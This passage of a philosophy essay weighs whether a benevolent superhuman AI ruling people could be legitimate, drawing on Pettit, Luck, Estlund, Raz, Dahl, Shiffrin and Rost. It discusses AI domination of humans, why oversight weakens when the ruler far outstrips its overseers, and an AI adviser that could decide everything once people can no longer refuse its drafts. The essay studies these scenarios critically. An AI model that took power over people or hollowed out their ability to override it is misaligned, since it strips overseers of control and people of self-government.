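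Sparrow may concede too much here. An AI that could not act against people's interests would still decide where the runway goes, and the residents still could not undo its decision. Pettit cares whether people control the interference they suffer, and a guarantee that the interference will be good gives them no control over it. But the guarantee removes much of what makes masters frightening. A slave with a kind master has to worry about the master's temper, debts and heirs. If the AI has none of these, its subjects have lost only control, and Sparrow has to say that losing control is bad even when it will never lead to any other harm.

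### Should people hope that there is no God?

Luck tests Sparrow's argument by applying it to a different superhuman being. He sets it out in four steps:

1. We should want to be free.
2. If so, we should not want anything to dominate us.
3. If so, we should not want a friendly superhuman AI to exist.
4. So we should not want a friendly superhuman AI to exist.

Luck then puts God in place of the AI. He means a being at least as powerful, knowledgeable and good as the AI, whatever else particular religions add. God's goodness would not prevent domination, since Sparrow says that even a benevolent dictator dominates. God might consult people before acting, but they could not remove God from power or look God in the eye as equals. If Sparrow is right about the AI, it seems people should also hope that God does not exist.

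Some atheists would happily accept that conclusion. Luck writes for people who would like there to be a God, whether or not they believe in one, and he thinks they should reject the first step. He asks them to compare two futures in which a friendly AI helps people invent technologies that slowly corrupt them, until they decide to attack any alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. In the first future, the AI cannot act against human interests, and people destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the second, the AI stops them. Luck thinks the second future is plainly better, even though the AI dominates people in it. He concludes that people should want the best amount of freedom rather than the most possible, and that the best amount leaves room for someone to stop them for the right reasons.

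The example shows that domination is not always the worst outcome, but it gives little support to the ruler in the test case. Luck's AI prevents people from exterminating others, whereas the AI ruler also decides school budgets. Luck says it would be wrong to stop a parent who scolds a child a little too harshly but right to stop one who burns a child with a cigarette, because interference has to be worth the freedom it takes away. By that standard, an AI that sought the best amount of freedom would leave most of government to people who could manage it, and step in only against atrocities. It would still dominate them in Pettit's sense, since they could not control when it stepped in, but they would make nearly all their own laws.

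The people in Luck's example have also become decadent and afraid, which gives the AI a reason to hold power over them. It would have much less reason to hold the same power over people who had matured and could be trusted with weapons.

Another weakness of the comparison with God is that someone could be glad of a God who watches over people and still object to one who governs them. Luck's God could intervene but might never do so, and believers who welcome God's existence do not usually expect God to run the government. Pettit once suggested that perhaps only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures, or whatever" could sustain the free republic he described. Luck takes this as a hint that Pettit's intuitions may differ from Sparrow's. But Pettit was describing officials who would keep to a republic's rules and whose actions citizens could contest.

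### Does the comparison with parents help?

Luck supports his view with the example of parenthood, citing Gheaus's argument that parents should dominate their children as little as they can while still caring for them properly. If some domination is good for children, then domination is not always wrong. But Luck writes that children's mental abilities make them vulnerable in ways that adults are not, so benevolent domination may be permissible for children without being permissible for adults. In a footnote, he mentions that someone could argue that humans, like children, are not mature enough to govern themselves and so need a friendly AI to rule them, but he does not make that argument himself.

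Given his caution, parenthood shows only that domination is sometimes permissible, which Luck's story about the aliens had already shown. The comparison would better support an AI that ruled immature people, who might need someone to decide for them. Mature people don't need this, so the AI would lose a parent's excuse for ruling them. A father who still chooses his daughter's clothes when she is forty wrongs her more clearly than he did when she was four, even if his taste has always been better than hers. If people matured, then, that would answer the objection that the AI stunts their growth, but it would strengthen the objection that they have a master.

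### Knowing best and being in charge

A defender of the AI could answer that its superior judgement justifies its rule. In *Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2007) calls this the expert/boss fallacy. He grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better than others which these are, but he denies that this knowledge alone gives them authority: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows far more about surgery than her patient, but her right to operate on him comes mainly from his consent.

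Most people never consented to their government, and people born under the AI would not have consented to it either, so authority over them needs another basis. Estlund proposes that a justification for ruling people must be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. Qualified views exclude crazy or vicious ones, such as a Nazi's, but include many that are mistaken. Even if the Pope knows God's will, Catholic doctrine cannot justify coercing atheists, because they can reasonably doubt that he knows it.

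Estlund thinks democracy passes this test, and uses jury trials to explain why. A jailer must carry out the verdict of a fair trial even when it is wrong, partly because trials tend to reach the right verdict. If courts decided by tossing a coin, people would have little reason to respect the result. Estlund thinks democratic laws bind people in a similar way, because democracy does better than chance and is the most accurate procedure that all qualified points of view could accept, though he doesn't claim it is the most accurate of all procedures.

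In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), the economist Bryan Caplan replies that "because I know best" seems a much better answer than "because there are more of us", and suspects that Estlund's test assumes the democratic conclusion it is supposed to support. Caplan is right that a majority gives orders too, and Estlund agrees. In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund says that his question is not rhetorical and that some bosses can answer it. But people in the majority can't say "there are more of us" for ever, because next year there may be fewer, whereas the AI's subjects never get a turn to rule.

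After a century of good rule, the AI might even pass Estlund's test. No sensible person could then deny that it forecasts epidemics better than people do. But reasonable people could still doubt that it knows how to weigh quiet against cheap flights, and accurate forecasts would not settle that. So Estlund's objection is weaker for matters of fact than for questions about what a society should aim at, and it would disappear if every reasonable person came to trust the AI about both. Sparrow's objection would remain, because the AI would still be their master however much they trusted it.

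In a 2000 essay, the American philosopher Seana Shiffrin argued that paternalism is wrong because of how it treats another person's judgement. On her account, people act paternalistically when they substitute their own judgement for someone else's, on a matter that is properly that person's to decide, because they think their judgement is better. This definition is wider than the usual one because it doesn't require them to be acting for the other person's good. *Identity Threat* applies the idea to two women, Tina and Ursula. Tina thinks she is better than Ursula at choosing where to study, so she tries to influence where Ursula goes. Ursula may well admit that Tina is her "educational superior", but she still has grounds for resentment because she has not admitted that Tina is entitled to guide her choices.

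The example matters for the AI because the AI is right that it judges better than its subjects, so it cannot insult them by underrating them. If it insults them, it does so by treating its better judgement as a licence to decide for them. A mature adult has grounds for this complaint that a two-year-old lacks. Kindness would not put this right. *What's Special About the Insult of Paternalism?* (Fox, 2019) argues that care and concern make a paternalist less blameworthy for wrongly violating someone's autonomy, but the violation is still wrong.

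No single resident is entitled to decide about a runway the way Ursula is entitled to decide about her own education. An AI that overrules a man who wants more flights may be protecting his neighbour's sleep. Shiffrin's complaint therefore applies to government only if a society's collective decisions properly belong to its members together. Colonised peoples have usually thought they do, but Arneson would deny that anyone has a right to a share in decisions that affect other people's lives.

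### When obeying helps you do what you already should

In *The Problem of Authority*, the Israeli legal philosopher Joseph Raz defends a view of authority that is friendlier to the AI. He thought that authorities exist to serve the people they direct. Suppose a woman has good reason to pay her fair share towards the roads but cannot work out what it is. She will come closer to it by paying what the tax office asks than by guessing. In Raz's view, this is the normal way to justify authority. An authority is legitimate over people if they follow the reasons they already have better by obeying it than by deciding for themselves.

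Estlund holds that being right never by itself gives anyone authority over others, while for Raz it can come close to doing so, provided that people actually act better when they obey. An ordinary government meets Raz's condition on some matters but not others, since an expert on medicines may know more about a drug than the ministry does. The AI would meet it on almost everything, because no expert would know more than it does.

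People also have to be able to tell when an authority meets the condition, and Placani (2021) doubts that they can. This is especially hard with political questions. Peter argues in *Political Authority and Expertise* that sufficiently robust expertise is often unavailable on the complex issues that governments face. The test case assumes that the AI has this expertise, but its subjects would need evidence of it. After a hundred years of AI rule, they could see that their hospitals were good but would have little idea what people would have achieved without the AI.

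Raz adds that authority is legitimate only on matters where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for yourself. Most people think we should choose our own spouses, even if an AI would choose better. Raz's view therefore supports AI rule only if governing is more like working out a tax bill, where getting it right matters more than doing it yourself.

People might want to decide political matters for themselves because it gives them practice. This reason is strong for immature people but weak for mature ones, who need only enough practice to keep their skills. People might instead want to take responsibility for how their country treats refugees, whether or not doing so teaches them anything, and that reason is as good for mature people as for anyone else. Raz's exception can therefore rest on growth, on something else, or on both, and a defender of the AI who shows that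 people mature under it has addressed only growth.

Even where Raz would tell people to obey the AI, he gives them no reason to make it irremovable. Following the tax office's figures brings the woman closer to paying her fair share whether or not voters can dismiss the office's director. If an irremovable AI's judgement worsened, its authority would lapse, but its subjects could not remove it.

### Guardians who really do know better

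The American political scientist Robert Dahl (1998), in *On Democracy*, considers a group of citizens who believe in everyone's equal worth, know better than most how to achieve the common good, and ask for exclusive power to do so. Plato called such rulers guardians. Dahl answers that people may let experts make subordinate decisions without giving up final control, and quotes the adage that experts should be "on tap, not on top". He also argues that governing takes more than scientific knowledge, since nearly every policy requires a trade-off between goods, such as preserving a wilderness and keeping miners' jobs. He expects power to corrupt guardians within a few years or generations, however worthy they begin.

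From this Dahl concludes that no adults are so definitely better qualified than others that they should have complete and final authority. The test case removes much of his support for that conclusion, because the AI is not one of those adults, it decides well, and power does not corrupt it. Shaveko, in *The democracy and substantive justice*, criticises several of Dahl's arguments against guardians as instrumental, because they defend democracy as a way to get something else. One is that an elite that knows the moral truth will not act on it unless the people control it. Such arguments fail if a guardian reliably delivers what democracy was supposed to deliver.

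Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, also notes that a superhuman AI might have the knowledge that Dahl thought no human group could have. Rost examines a much more limited arrangement than the test case. In it, a superhuman AI has authority over one defined field, such as checking that countries keep a treaty, and human institutions can suspend or dissolve its role and must renew it periodically. Rost asks whether this AI would be legitimate, accountable, correctable, non-dominating, confined to its field, and safe to rely on if something failed.

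The arrangement fails four of these six tests for structural reasons, though better design might fix two of the failures. Courts could enforce the limits of the AI's field, and several AIs could check each other so that one breakdown would not be catastrophic. The other two failures concern legitimacy and domination, and Rost thinks they need new political theory. Existing theories assume that the governed can roughly follow their rulers' reasoning. Legislators cannot run a central bank, but they can see whether inflation is on target, question the governor and appoint another. If one of these checks is weak, the others may still work. But they all require someone who can judge the ruler's performance, so they weaken together when the ruler is far more capable than everyone who oversees it.

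Rost took these tests from theories that favour self-government, so someone who judges governments only by their results will not accept them. Rost answers that the tests do not condemn every undemocratic institution, since central banks largely pass the one on accountability. Rule by the AI also fails the test on legitimacy only if people cannot follow the AI's reasons even when it explains them. If the AI were merely hard to inspect, engineers might solve the problem.

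Rost mentions effects on human agency and development as a plausible further test but does not use it. The arrangement therefore fails whether or not the AI stunts people. Ordinary maturity would not solve the problem, which is the gap between people and the AI, because even the wisest adult would still be far behind.

### What growing up would change

Dahl lists the advantages of democracy separately, which makes it easier to see which ones mature people would still lack under a benevolent AI. One advantage is that democracy promotes human development, which Dahl treats as an empirical claim and calls "highly plausible but unproved". People who matured under the AI would disprove that claim in their own case, along with the objections that Kant's walking cart and Mill's passive subjects illustrate.

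Another advantage is self-determination, or living under laws you have chosen. Dahl admits that outvoted citizens do not get the laws they chose, but they may still choose the process because they think it the fairest available. The AI's mature subjects cannot effectively choose even the process. Moral responsibility is a further advantage. "How can you be responsible for decisions that you cannot control?" Dahl asks. A mature citizen is able to take responsibility for her country, but under the AI she has no opportunity to do so. If the AI turns away a ship of refugees, she can think the decision wrong and publish her reasons, but she cannot share in making it or help to reverse it.

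One voter among millions controls very little, so she might not have much more responsibility in a democracy than under an AI. But voters can change a policy together, and she can fairly blame herself if she never tried. Some people would be glad to escape that responsibility. Sparrow allows that people should perhaps agree to become an AI's pets in some circumstances, as long as they recognise the prospect as a "threat rather than promise". Mature people might accept a master to avoid famine, for example, and still lose something.

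The complaints of Sparrow and Shiffrin, Dahl's points about self-determination and responsibility, and Rost's findings do not depend on people being stunted. Neither does Estlund's objection, though it does depend on reasonable people doubting the AI. Unlike the developmental argument, these objections would still hold even if clubs and schools were proven to teach everything that governing does. But they rely much more on controversial views about what people owe each other, which no experiment with jurors or factory workers could settle.

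Growth still matters to the complaint about mastery, because people who failed to grow up could end up with a master even if they had never voted for one and no machine had seized power. The immature people with an AI adviser have the right to refuse its drafts, but they can no longer tell a bad draft from a good one or run the hospitals without the adviser. Rost points out that a formal power to override an AI is insufficient if people lack the practical capacity to use it. An adviser that knew people would never refuse its drafts could decide everything.
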